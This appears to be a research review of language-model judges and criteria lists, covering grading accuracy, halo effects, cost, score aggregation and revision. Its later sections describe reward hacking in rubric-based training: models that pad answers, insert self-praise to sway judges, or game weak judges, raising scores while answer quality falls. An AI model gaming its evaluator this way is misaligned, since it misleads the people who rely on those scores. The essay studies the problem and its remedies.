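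Lists of correct answers have a similar problem because they are rarely complete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that judging 624 answers against reference answers wrongly accepted five and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. In one set of 26 answers that didn't match the references but that annotators considered correct, judges with only the references gave average scores of about 0.3, while judges with facts retrieved from other sources gave 0.65 to 0.78. A match with the reference answer is therefore strong evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it is wrong.

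*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) found both effects in physics. Giving judges the official solution helped them reject wrong answers that looked plausible. It didn't help with rough estimates, where a human marker accepted any value in a reasonable range but the models rejected some of these values. It also seemed to make judges reject more answers that were correct but worded differently, and a critic that does this tells students to fix correct work.

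Grading a range of answers can reveal some of these gaps. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a test of the knowledge needed to teach early reading, found valid synonyms missing from its lists of accepted answers when many models kept giving the same unlisted word. When good answers repeatedly fail the same criterion, whoever wrote it should check it before deciding that the answers are wrong.

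Specific criteria can also go out of date. One OpenBioRQ criterion requires answers to say that no treatment targeting the brain's waste-clearance system has entered an Alzheimer's trial. Once one does, the criterion will penalize accurate answers. "Describes the current state of clinical trials correctly" would still be valid, but only a judge with up-to-date information could apply it. If the author keeps the specific version, they can note its source and when it was last checked, so that the next person at least knows what to look up.

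## Should the critic check one criterion at a time or all at once?

The model can check each criterion in a separate call, take one aspect at a time, or work through the whole list in a single call. Separate calls keep one verdict from influencing the next and tend to produce more written comments, but they cost more. With recent models, they have made little difference to the accuracy of individual verdicts, and a single call with the whole rubric may well be better for an overall score.

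### What separate calls cost

Suppose a text has 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and providers charge for) and a list has 40 criteria of 30 tokens each. Every call has to include the text:

| Method | Calls | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| One criterion at a time | 40 | 40 × (2,000 + 30) = 81,200 |
| Eight aspects of five criteria | 8 | 8 × (2,000 + 150) = 17,200 |
| Whole list | 1 | 2,000 + 1,200 = 3,200 |

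Splitting the list across k calls requires the model to read kT + C tokens, where T is the length of the text and C is the length of the whole list. Nearly all of the extra tokens come from rereading the text, so separate calls add many more tokens for a long report than for a short chat reply.

Caching can reduce the extra cost of checking one criterion at a time. Many providers store the opening of a prompt and charge less when a later call begins the same way. If stored tokens cost a tenth of the normal price and the text comes before the criterion, the 40 calls cost as much as 11,000 tokens at the normal price. If the criterion comes first, the prompts differ almost from the start, and the developer pays full price for the text each time.

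Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, measured the difference in cost. Three inexpensive judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) each gave about 5,000 verdicts on essays, exam answers, chatbot replies and dialogues, once with a separate call for each criterion and once with a single call for each piece of work. Separate calls required 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, because most of the cost was for the judges' output, and a judge has to write a verdict and an explanation for every criterion either way. The pieces were mostly short, with about five criteria each, so the difference would probably be larger for a 2,000-token text with 40 criteria.

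Separate calls can run at the same time, so they needn't be slower. Each failed call also loses fewer verdicts. Nine of DeepSeek's separate calls failed, which lost nine verdicts, while five failed whole-list calls lost 24.

### More comments, but more unhelpful ones

For written feedback, the most direct comparison is Yuan and colleagues' test on Reddit posts. Their critics received the 25 criteria either one at a time or in six aspects of about four criteria each:

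| Critic | Valid feedback, single → grouped | Criteria criticized, single → grouped | Helpful share of criticisms, single → grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together-7B | 63.0% → 81.0% | 39.6% → 14.3% | 63.1% → 67.8% |
| LongAlpaca | 78.5% → 98.5% | 48.0% → 42.4% | 62.1% → 55.5% |
| Command | 95.0% → 97.8% | 69.1% → 52.9% | 77.0% → 71.6% |
| GPT-4 | 100% → 100% | 69.5% → 57.5% | 83.8% → 88.2% |

Every critic criticized the posts on fewer criteria when it checked the criteria in groups rather than in separate calls. For GPT-4, these percentages work out to about 17 comments per post with separate calls, 14.6 of them helpful, and about 14 with groups, 12.7 of them helpful. Separate calls therefore gave the writer about three more comments per post, about two of them helpful.

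Some of the extra criticism may have been unnecessary, because the grader could give credit for a comment on a criterion that the post already met. A critic that gets a whole call for one criterion may also be more likely to report a problem where there is none. If so, separate calls would most annoy writers whose work is already good.

Grouping also meant that much more of the two weakest critics' output counted as feedback, rather than general writing advice or a restatement of the criterion. Perhaps a weak model given only one criterion has little else to write about. Yuan and colleagues conclude that grouping doesn't change overall performance much and is more efficient, since it needs six calls per post instead of 25. They didn't test all 25 criteria in one call.

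### The halo effect

The main argument for checking each criterion in a separate call is that it should reduce the halo effect, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike described in human raters in 1920. A language model may be especially prone to this effect when it gives all its verdicts in one call, because each verdict becomes part of the input for the next.

Good work tends to do well on many criteria, so a fair test needs work that is good in some respects and bad in others. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) collected 425 questions about images, each with two answers. Human annotators chose the better answer on one criterion at a time. For 315 of the questions, each answer was better on at least one criterion.

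Four judges then made the same choices, either in separate calls or in one call that told them to treat each criterion independently. In the table, a judge "notices" a conflict if it picks different answers on at least two criteria where people did so, even if it gets the winners the wrong way round:

| Judge and type of question | Correct verdicts, separate → joint | Conflicts noticed, separate → joint |
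|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, open-ended | 69.6% → 64.9% | 66.0% → 38.8% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning | 69.8% → 63.2% | 84.4% → 58.7% |
| o4-mini, open-ended | 69.7% → 68.8% | 64.6% → 58.7% |
| o4-mini, reasoning | 80.9% → 75.6% | 83.5% → 77.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, open-ended | 63.7% → 67.1% | 66.5% → 62.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning | 73.1% → 71.0% | 75.9% → 56.9% |
| GPT-5, open-ended | 68.5% → 70.4% | 62.6% → 60.7% |
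| GPT-5, reasoning | 77.4% → 79.6% | 78.9% → 82.6% |

Judging all the criteria together made GPT-4o much worse and GPT-5 slightly better. The other two models had mixed results on open-ended questions and did worse on reasoning. In seven of the eight comparisons, the judge detected fewer conflicts when it gave all its verdicts at once.

One question asked for a man's hair colour, hairstyle and age, with the age given as a single ten-year bracket. The first answer gave "30s" but invented period clothing. The second gave "late 30s to early 40s", which broke the instruction, but otherwise kept to what was visible. With separate calls, o4-mini correctly preferred the first answer for completeness and the second for factual accuracy. In the joint call, it again criticized the second answer's age range under completeness, then repeated the complaint under factual accuracy. It also credited the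 first answer for mentioning the period clothing, which it no longer treated as invented, and preferred that answer on both criteria.

Joint judging can raise the share of questions on which every verdict is right, even when average accuracy falls. For o4-mini on open-ended questions, this share rose from 32.8% to 36.8%. This is probably because errors cluster if the verdicts tend to agree with one another, so the verdicts are more often all right or all wrong. Xiong and colleagues deliberately kept questions with conflicts between criteria. A halo effect would do less damage on ordinary work, where the better answer often wins on most criteria.

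### Do models have more of a halo than people?

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured the effect in essay grading. The method estimates the score each essay should get on each criterion, given the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and the criterion's difficulty. It then compares these estimates with the actual scores. If essays that score higher than expected on grammar also tend to score higher than expected on argument, the differences are correlated, which suggests a halo effect.

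Twelve models scored Portuguese essays on five criteria, and the residual correlations between their scores on different criteria averaged 0.26. In the planned comparison, the average was 0.15 for trained people who had graded English essays. The difference suggested that the models had a stronger halo effect, but the essays, language and criteria also differed.

Sunkavalli then had the models grade the English essays on the same traits as the human raters, and analyzed all the scores together. On one set of essays, the models' correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.36, while the two human raters' were 0.36 and 0.47. On another set, the models' ranged from 0.27 to 0.58, and the human raters' were 0.53 and 0.59. No model showed more halo than the more halo-prone human rater on either set.

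Sunkavalli still considers the question unresolved. The human raters' figures were 0.00 to 0.26 when analyzed alone but 0.36 to 0.59 in the joint analysis, so the result depends heavily on how the figures are calculated. Sunkavalli also ran the second comparison only after seeing the first, and might not have done so if the first had favoured the models.

Separate calls have a clearer effect. When six of the cheaper models scored each criterion in its own call, the median correlation between criteria fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six models improved. The lower correlation doesn't measure how accurate the scores are, because a judge can make independent mistakes on every criterion.

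Even with a separate call for each criterion, a judge could apply the same general idea of quality every time. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested this with versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5. The models scored 1,600 news summaries on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, with a separate prompt for each criterion. Crowd workers had rated the four criteria almost interchangeably, while experts had distinguished them. The models' scores were closer to the experts' in this respect, but neither model reproduced the experts' pattern.

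The researchers also looked inside the models for features, or patterns of internal activity, that tracked the experts' ratings. When they chose these features twice for the same criterion, using different summaries each time, the two sets overlapped by 86% for Gemma and 83% for Qwen. Sets chosen for different criteria overlapped by only 62% and 40%, so the models did respond to which criterion they were given.

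But a model can distinguish a criterion from others and still apply it badly. Both models' fluency scores agreed with the experts' less than chance would predict, with alphas of −0.42 and −0.11. This may be partly because the prompt penalized formatting faults and all the summaries were in lower case.

### Are separate verdicts more accurate?

If the halo effect were a serious problem for recent judges, separate calls should make their verdicts more accurate. Rao and Callison-Burch's cost comparison also tested this, with three judges on nine sets of work. Checking the whole list at once was clearly better in two of the 27 comparisons and clearly worse in two. The two methods were equivalent to within five percentage points in 16, and the remaining seven comparisons were inconclusive.

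Checking the whole list at once produced clear gains only on essays by learners of English, where Luna and Gemini each improved by about six points. Both judges were much too harsh on these essays when each criterion had a separate call, and slightly less harsh with the whole list. Luna's scores, for example, went from 1.28 levels below the human ratings to 1.05 below. The gain probably came more from this reduced harshness than from better reading, since Luna's accuracy on the cohesion criterion fell from 45% to 33%. The clear losses were Luna's on long answers to questions and Gemini's on chatbot replies.

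These averages don't show how many individual verdicts differed between the two methods: 24% for Luna, 12% for Gemini and 23% for DeepSeek. Some of this was ordinary inconsistency, because repeating the same whole-list calls changed 14%, 7% and 12% of verdicts. The method evidently caused some of the other changes, but the new verdicts were about as likely to be wrong as right. A developer comparing chatbots can probably ignore these changes, but a student who gets feedback on one essay might receive noticeably different advice.

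### How long a list can one call handle?

A model may overlook criteria on a long list, but the studies comparing separate calls for each criterion with a single call for all of them used fairly short lists. Xiong and colleagues used at most five criteria at a time, and Rao and Callison-Burch at most ten. With ten criteria per dialogue, Luna was equally accurate with both methods, Gemini was 2.6 points worse with the whole list, and DeepSeek was 3 points better. There were only 25 dialogues, so these differences could be due to chance.

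Recent models almost always return a verdict for every criterion when the prompt requires one. Luna and Gemini each gave about 5,000 verdicts when checking whole lists and left none out. DeepSeek left out one and gave another twice, not counting calls that failed completely. Current models therefore seem able to keep track of short lists, but a model could return 40 verdicts without checking each criterion carefully.

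Small error rates also add up. If a model applies each criterion correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get every criterion right 90% of the time on a list of ten, but only 67% of the time on a list of 40. Checking each criterion in a separate call has the same problem, unless it raises accuracy on each criterion.

A developer can test whether a list of 40 criteria is too long for one call by planting a fault that breaks, say, the 35th. The list is too long if the critic finds the fault when given only that criterion but misses it when given all 40. Moving the criterion to the top of the list would show whether its position caused the miss. The obvious first remedy is to split the list into aspects and make one call for each, because eight calls cost far less than 40.

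### Why did splitting the rubric do worse?

The US research institute RAND clearly favoured checking all the criteria in a single call. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) tested five grading methods with five models on four sets of expert-graded work. One method gave the judge the whole rubric in a single prompt, another split the rubric by criterion, and a third used a list of items. In the other two, a model or a program improved the prompt automatically.

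The researchers measured normalized mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the model's score and the expert's as a share of the scale. If the model gives a 6 and the expert gives an 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, the error is 20 percentage points. The single rubric reduced this error the most, by 9 to 25 points, and sometimes matched or beat human graders who weren't experts. Splitting the rubric did consistently worse than simpler methods. Automatically improving the prompt also did badly, often because it fitted the prompt too closely to artificial examples.

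RAND's result doesn't necessarily contradict the case for separate calls, because a method can do well on one measure and badly on another. RAND measured overall scores, Xiong and colleagues measured verdicts on single criteria, and Yuan and colleagues measured written comments.

One reason is that errors in separate verdicts don't necessarily cancel. Suppose a judge scores five criteria from 0 to 4 and is half a point too harsh on each. The total will be 2.5 points out of 20 too low, or 12.5 percentage points. Adding criteria averages out only independent errors, as the reliability formula in the section on list length shows. Luna's extra harshness with separate calls is the kind of shared error that would remain.

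A halo effect may even bring a judge's overall score closer to an expert's, because the expert is also influenced by an overall impression. A formula that adds up separate verdicts on each criterion may not match the expert as well. The halo effect also makes the judge less useful to a writer who wants to know which part of the work is weak. These explanations fit the results, but the RAND comparison doesn't establish which of them, if any, is right.

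The difference between scores and verdicts doesn't fully explain the disagreement, however. Rao and Callison-Burch measured individual verdicts and still found little advantage for separate calls. Their judges were newer than GPT-4o, whose performance dropped most under joint judging, so some of the disagreement probably comes from improvements in the models.

*AutoSCORE* (2025) also found that some structure can improve overall scoring. One model call extracts the parts of a student's answer relevant to the rubric, and a second call uses them to assign a score. This improved accuracy and agreement with human graders on four sets of student answers, especially with complex rubrics. The second call could still use all the evidence together, which may be why this worked better than RAND's split rubric. Dev and colleagues suggest that a list of items may help small models or tasks with many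 criteria, but that it should be compared with the single rubric first.

One call with the whole rubric is a sensible default if only a score is needed. For written feedback, checking one aspect at a time is a reasonable compromise, with separate calls for criteria that the critic tends to miss. A developer who needs both can use different calls for the score and the comments, but should expect them to disagree occasionally. For example, a writer might get 9 out of 10 with a page of serious complaints and not know which to believe.

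### Combining verdicts into a score

A judge that returns separate verdicts needs a rule for combining them, usually a weighted sum, as in HealthBench. Rao and Callison-Burch's Autorubric software changes a negative result to 0. If the list contains only penalties, its score starts at 1 and falls with each penalty that applies. With penalties of 5 and 3, for instance, work that incurs only the smaller one scores 1 − 3/8, or 0.63.

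The software also lets a judge answer that it can't assess a criterion, and how that answer is counted can change the score a good deal. Suppose there are five criteria worth 2 points each, and a reply meets three, fails one and can't be assessed on the fifth. Leaving out the fifth gives 6/8, or 0.75, while counting it as zero gives 6/10, or 0.60. Leaving it out seems fairer if the judge lacks information, such as a product label, but not if the reply is too vague to check.

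A sum can also mislead when criteria overlap or depend on one another. Consider two new replies to the person who asked about acetaminophen. Reply A says to take no more than 8,000 mg in 24 hours, counting every medicine that contains the drug. Reply B says not to take more than the package label allows. Each criterion is worth one point:

| Criterion | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| States a maximum for 24 hours | Pass | Fail |
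| Gives that maximum in milligrams | Pass | Fail |
| Says that the maximum covers all medicines containing acetaminophen | Pass | Fail |
| Sets the maximum at 4,000 mg or less | Fail | Fail |
| Refers the person to the package label | Fail | Pass |
| **Total** | **3** | **1** |

Reply A wins easily, although it recommends a limit twice the usual maximum for adults. It earns its first two points for nearly the same thing, since any reply that gives a maximum in milligrams also states a maximum. Merging those two criteria would help a little, as would a weighting like RRD's, which reduces double counting, but reply A would still win by 2 to 1.

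The bigger problem is that meeting the first three criteria is valuable only if the maximum is safe. Giving the fourth criterion more weight wouldn't help, because both replies fail it. One solution is to award the first three points only if the fourth criterion is met, which leaves reply A with 0 and reply B with 1. Another is to subtract 5 points for stating a maximum above 4,000 mg, which reply A does and reply B doesn't.

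When a scoring rule makes other points depend on one criterion, a mistake on that criterion has a larger effect on the score. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of safe limits, one in 20 replies with a safe limit will lose all the points that depend on it. Such a criterion is worth checking in a separate call, perhaps more than once, even if the judge checks the rest of the list in one call.

A final model call can replace the formula, as in Farzi and Dietz's work on search results. It might flag 8,000 mg as dangerous even without a special rule. But the reason for the final score is then harder to check, and the overall impression that separate calls were meant to keep out can influence the score again.

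### Putting written feedback in order

Written feedback doesn't need a total score, but the critic should still decide which comments to put first. If it follows the order of the list, a comment about tone may come before one about an overdose. The points assigned to each criterion provide a rough order, and so do severity ratings like those in Lan and colleagues' critiques, but neither always gives the best one. For example, a writer should usually fix an essay's structure before its punctuation, even if both are worth the same number of points, because the badly punctuated paragraphs may be cut or rewritten.

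Separate calls also produce repetition. For reply B, they would result in four complaints: it states no maximum, gives no figure in milligrams, doesn't mention other medicines and sets no safe limit. One new sentence could fix all four, so the critic should combine them into a single comment. Separate calls can also produce contradictory suggestions, such as a fuller explanation of liver damage and a shorter reply, because neither call has access to the other's comment.

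A final call to the model can merge the comments, resolve contradictions and put the most serious faults first. It may also drop a valid comment or soften a serious one, so each merged comment should list the numbers of the criteria it covers. A program can then check that every failed criterion still appears. For reply A, the first comment should be that 8,000 mg a day could cause serious liver damage and that the limit must come down to 4,000 mg or less. The missing reference to the package label can come second.

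## Does the work improve when it is revised to meet the list?

Revising work to meet a criteria list usually raises its score on that list. Fewer studies test whether the work also improves by some other standard, and their results conflict. When writers revised essays using a rubric and detailed feedback, a judge without the rubric also found the essays improved. But when researchers trained a model on lists of medical criteria, it met more of those criteria and did much worse on other criteria written by physicians.

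### Models that revise their own answers

The usual procedure is a loop:

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. The same model, or another one, checks the draft against each criterion.
3. It explains each failure and suggests a change.
4. The first model rewrites the draft using this critique.

The loop ends when the answer meets every criterion or after a fixed number of rounds. For the acetaminophen reply, the first round might add the dose in milligrams and a 24-hour maximum, and the second might replace "a few days" with a number.

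TICK, the 2024 method that turns an instruction into a short checklist, was an early test of this loop. It uses the yes-or-no answers to guide each rewrite. Checklist feedback worked better than unstructured self-criticism and raised one model's score on the reasoning questions in LiveBench, a general benchmark, by 7.8 percentage points. LiveBench questions have known answers, so this gain didn't depend on a judge applying the same checklist again.

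Later gains look much larger, but the graders usually applied the same criteria that the model had just revised to meet. This was true of RefineBench, where the full checklist more than doubled Gemini 2.5 Pro's pass rate, and of Yen and colleagues' test of critics given the grading rubric. The test is circular if the list is only a substitute for quality in general, but not if the criteria are what the user actually wants. If a client requires a report to be under 500 words, for example, a report that now meets the limit is better.

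The grader matters too. Rao and Callison-Burch had a small Llama model review ten scientific papers, starting from a vague one-line instruction. A judge scored the reviews on ten yes-or-no criteria, and another model call used the failures to rewrite the instruction once. The researchers then repeated the test with a different grader and new reviews:

| Instruction for the reviewer | Score from Gemini 3 Flash | Score from GPT-5.4 mini |
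|---|---|---|
| One vague line | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Revised once using the criteria | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Prepared by experts | 0.82 | 0.78 |

Gemini, one of the two graders, had also supplied the feedback for the revision. With the other grader, the gain fell from 0.38 to 0.16, and the revised instruction no longer scored above the experts' instruction. Some of that difference could be chance, because there were only ten papers. Both graders used the same ten criteria, so the test doesn't show whether the reviews improved in other ways.

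### People who revise with feedback

The writing experiment in *iRULER* included a judge that didn't use the rubric. In the experiment, 48 university students revised argumentative essays of about 200 words that had scored around 60 out of 100. The students were randomly divided into three equal groups. One group got an overall score and general comments. Another got a rubric with four criteria (content, organization, vocabulary and language use) and a score for each. The third could also click on any score to see why the essay had received it, why it hadn't received a higher one, and which edits would raise it. All three groups could get suggested edits from a model.

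| Feedback | Gain according to a judge without the rubric | Gain according to a judge with the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| General comments | 16.1 | 16.2 |
| Rubric and scores | 19.2 | 23.8 |
| Rubric, scores, explanations and targeted edits | 26.7 | 30.8 |

The rubric and scores added 7.6 points to the improvement when the judge used the same rubric, but 3.1 when it didn't. More than half of the apparent benefit may come from using the same criteria to guide the revision and to judge it, although these differences are uncertain with 16 people per group. The full version's advantage over general comments was large and statistically significant with both judges. The explanations and targeted edits accounted for about 70% of that advantage when the judge didn't have the rubric, and about half when it did.

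Two English tutors scored half of the essays from the experiment without knowing which feedback each writer had received. Their total scores agreed well with the rubric judge's (a weighted kappa of 0.88) and somewhat less well with the other judge's (0.76). This agreement makes the judges' scores more credible, but the paper doesn't use the tutors' scores to compare the three groups.

Some of the improvement was the model's own writing, because participants could accept its edits. The researchers therefore had everyone revise one essay without help before the main task and another afterwards. According to the rubric judge, the second unaided revision improved its essay more than the first had. The difference was 4.2 points in the group with general comments, 6.3 with the rubric and 9.7 with the full version. This suggests that people learned something, but the test came straight after the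 task, so it can't show how long the effect lasts.

Writers found rubric feedback only slightly more helpful than general comments, even though both judges recorded larger improvements with it.

Everyone in this experiment used the same four criteria. Only the follow-up study of six people, described earlier, tested revision with criteria the writers had chosen themselves. Their writing scores rose by 10.5 points on average, but they were changing their rubrics at the same time, and the study had no comparison group.

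In *Using Learning Progressions to Guide AI Feedback for Science Learning*, Xia, Yuruk and colleagues (2026) tested whether feedback needs an expert's rubric for each task. Their alternative was a learning progression, a general description of the stages through which students' understanding develops. Middle-school students were given the flammability, density and volume of four gases and asked which could be the same substance. GPT-5.1 wrote two pieces of feedback on each of 207 answers, one using an expert rubric with five criteria and the other using a rubric it had derived from the progression.

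Two people rated the feedback from 0 to 2 on ten features, such as accuracy, tone and whether it gave clear next steps. None of the measurable differences was statistically significant. The largest was in how well the feedback prompted students to reflect, which averaged 1.61 with the expert rubric and 1.53 with the derived one. But most averages were close to 2, and all 414 pieces of feedback got full marks for accuracy, so the scale had little room to show a difference.

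One example suggests what such a scale could miss. A student wrote that gases A and B could be the same because they share properties, which they don't. Both pieces of feedback corrected this, but only the one based on the expert rubric included a question about why flammability and density identify a substance better than volume does. No student revised an answer in this study, so it measures the quality of the feedback and not its effect on the work. The study also didn't include feedback written without a rubric, so it can't show whether either rubric helped.

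*Can LLM Feedback Enhance Review Quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger trial with people, which used only a few broad criteria. At the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, more than 20,000 randomly selected peer reviews received feedback from a system that looked for vague comments, misunderstandings of the paper and unprofessional remarks. Of the reviewers who got feedback, 27% changed their reviews, which became 80 words longer on average. Researchers who didn't know which version was which found the revised reviews more informative. But that comparison covers only reviewers who chose to revise, so the effect on a typical review was smaller. The trial compared feedback with no feedback, so it can't show whether a longer list would have worked better.

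### Criteria as training rewards

Developers also use criteria lists to train models, which is like revising the model itself. In the most common method, the model writes several answers to a question and a judge scores each one against the list. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like those that scored above the group's average. The strength of the push depends on each answer's advantage:

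A = (R − mean of the group's scores) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Here R is the answer's score. If all the answers get the same score, the model learns nothing from them. A single all-or-nothing verdict produces many ties, which is one reason to use several criteria. In one medical experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), merging each list into a single pass-or-fail item produced identical scores within about two thirds of the groups of answers.

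Two 2025 papers, *Rubrics as Rewards* and *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models*, helped establish this approach, both using criteria written for each request. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) asked whether the list should also change during training, since a model may develop faults that nobody expected. One example from earlier work is an answer that includes self-praise, such as "The following advice is the most relevant", which persuades the judge that the advice is relevant.

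In their method, another model compares eight answers from the model being trained with eight from an earlier version. It turns the differences into criteria, removes duplicates and adds about eight to the human-written list for that question. The human lists for general questions averaged 10.4 criteria, so this nearly doubles their length. The researchers trained a small Qwen model with several kinds of reward and tested it on two outside benchmarks:

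| Reward during training | AlpacaEval win rate | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% |
| One overall score, no list | 42.2% | 26.9% | 51.0% |
| Model-written list | 39.5% | 28.2% | 51.5% |
| Human-written list | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% |
| Human list plus general requirements | 44.4% | 30.3% | 53.8% |
| Human list plus criteria from single answers | 48.1% | 29.4% | 51.1% |
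| Human list plus renewed criteria | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% |

Renewing the criteria worked better than adding general requirements to every list or drawing criteria from one answer at a time. The last method also makes the list longer, so length alone probably doesn't explain the result. The model trained with renewed criteria also scored higher on the original human-written lists, 63.2% compared with 61.0%.

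The middle column is less encouraging. The human-written lists raised the win rate on AlpacaEval by 16 points, but the gain disappeared after the adjustment for length. On this benchmark, the model had apparently learned mainly to write longer answers. With renewed criteria, a gain of about two points remained after the adjustment.

Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to add missing criteria. Suppose that true quality is a weighted sum of all the criteria that matter. Let g be the direction in which training would change the model if the list were complete, and ĝ the direction in which it does change the model. Then:

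‖g − ĝ‖ ≤ S × (sum of the absolute weights of the missing criteria)

The factor S measures how sensitive the probabilities of the model's answers are to changes in the model. Omitting one criterion with a large weight can therefore distort training more than omitting several minor ones. But this is only a limit on the error, and adding a criterion lowers it only if the criterion matters.

### Meeting every criterion and getting worse

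Suppose a model revises the acetaminophen reply, which met three of the twelve criteria, until it meets all of them. It adds a dose, a daily maximum, warnings about cold remedies, liver disease and drinking, a reference to the label, and the symptoms that need urgent care. The reply still opens with its most dangerous phrase, which calls the drug completely safe. The useful advice is now harder to find, and a reader who believes the opening may not read the six new sentences that follow.

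*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a similar result. The researchers trained a small Qwen model on lists of medical criteria, then gave it the message "My baby has a fever." It replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both criteria physicians had written for that case. One was that the answer shouldn't bury the advice to seek care in a long text.

On the medical test, the model's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on criteria like those it had trained on, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on physicians' criteria that the researchers had kept out of training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rather than a physician, applied both sets of criteria. But two judges given no criteria also preferred the untrained model's answers, one in about two thirds of comparisons and the other in 94%.

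The researchers then changed the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases to see how each change affected the score against the list. Naming one more relevant item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. An answer with both changes would therefore score higher than the original. Recommending a risky and unnecessary test did not lower the score, because no criterion ruled it out.

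*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports the same conflict with another Qwen model. Reward hacking means raising the measured score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. Three strong judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical questions when they used the list, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a scale from 1 to 7, training had raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

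Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the lists reward too much relative to what they penalize. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that check whether a claim is true or rule something out carried only 8.6%. Facts that an answer should contain are easy to list, but nobody can list every way in which it could mislead. During training, the share of criteria for containing something that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share it met of those that check truth or rule something out fell slightly.

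Weak judges create a different problem, because the model can learn to satisfy the judge without meeting the criterion. When GPT-4o mini was the judge, the three strong judges unanimously rejected 39% of the medical passes it newly awarded early in training and 65% by the end. With a stronger judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. In about a third of all the wrongly awarded passes, the judge accepted an answer that met only some of a criterion's several requirements, which is a practical reason to split such criteria.

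Training on a list doesn't always make answers worse. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, both judges that weren't given criteria strongly preferred the trained model's creative writing. Rao and Callison-Burch trained a model on lists of about seven criteria for following instructions. Its average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 while its answers became a third shorter. With another judge, the gain was a smaller 0.023, which could have been chance. Lists may be safer when they contain the user's instructions than when they are meant to describe good medical advice.

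Most of this evidence comes from training runs of hundreds of steps, and a single revision gives a model much less opportunity to exploit a list. But one participant in the *iRULER* experiment complained that the suggested edits could keep lengthening a text without adding content.

### How well do the remedies work?

The easiest safeguard is to keep some criteria out of the revision or training process and use them only as a test. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, this revealed the problem early, when the score on the physicians' criteria fell from about 56 to 36 within the first 50 of 300 training steps. Mahmoud and colleagues used HealthBench in a similar way. The model trained with the weak judge did best on it at step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, although that judge's scores never gave a reason to stop. Developers can use held-out criteria to decide when to stop,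 but this doesn't fix the list. The held-out criteria also need to cover different faults from those used in revision or training. If a list rewards only added facts, a random half of it will probably miss the same things as the other half.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also tested several changes to the reward while keeping the questions the same:

| Reward | Physicians' held-out criteria | Criteria like those in training |
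|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of separate verdicts | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| The same, with half the maximum answer length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Criteria in groups, with credit only if the whole group passes | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a clause describing a serious failure | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| The same groups without the failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |

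Limiting length made almost no difference, even though it shortened the answers by 42%. Grouping the criteria, or giving one score for the whole list, recovered about a third of the loss without changing any criterion. This supports the paper's argument that simply adding up verdicts lets a model make up for a serious omission with easy points. But every trained model still did much worse than the untrained one on the physicians' criteria, so how the verdicts are combined can't explain the whole loss. Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation, that the lists leave out important faults, could account for some of the rest.

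There is little evidence for negative criteria, the obvious response to missing faults. Mahmoud and colleagues propose them without testing them. The closest test is of the failure clauses in the table, which withhold credit for a whole group if, for example, the answer delays urgent care. Removing these clauses lowered the score on the physicians' criteria by 2.3 points, a difference small enough to be chance. They had a larger effect in the test on the untrained model's answers, where, with the clauses, an unnecessary risky medical test lowered the score by 5.8 points. Negative criteria can also catch only faults that someone has thought of, such as the phrase "completely safe".

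A separate overall judgement can catch faults missing from the list. In both studies of over-fitting, judges without a list noticed that the medical answers had become worse. One such judge isn't enough, though, because they can disagree. On science questions, one judge preferred the untrained model in 90% of comparisons and the other in only 1%. An overall score is also a weak replacement for a list. In Rezaei and colleagues' experiment, a model trained only on overall scores did worse on every benchmark than one trained on human-written lists. An overall judgement seems more useful as a check on the finished work.

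The best direct evidence of improvement on outside benchmarks is for renewing the list, but the gain was small after adjusting for length, and Rezaei and colleagues didn't test whether renewal prevents the decline seen in medical answers. Several methods build on the idea. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria in response to the model's errors while keeping the original requirements, and checks the result with three stronger judges and separate questions. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the list at each step so that the model can't adapt to one fixed set of criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs weaknesses in the list before training starts.

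Renewing the criteria can also expose faults that the original writers would have been unlikely to list. One criterion that emerged during Rezaei and colleagues' training was that an answer should avoid "over-specification and over-enumeration". That criterion would have given the critic a reason to ask for cuts to the revised acetaminophen reply.
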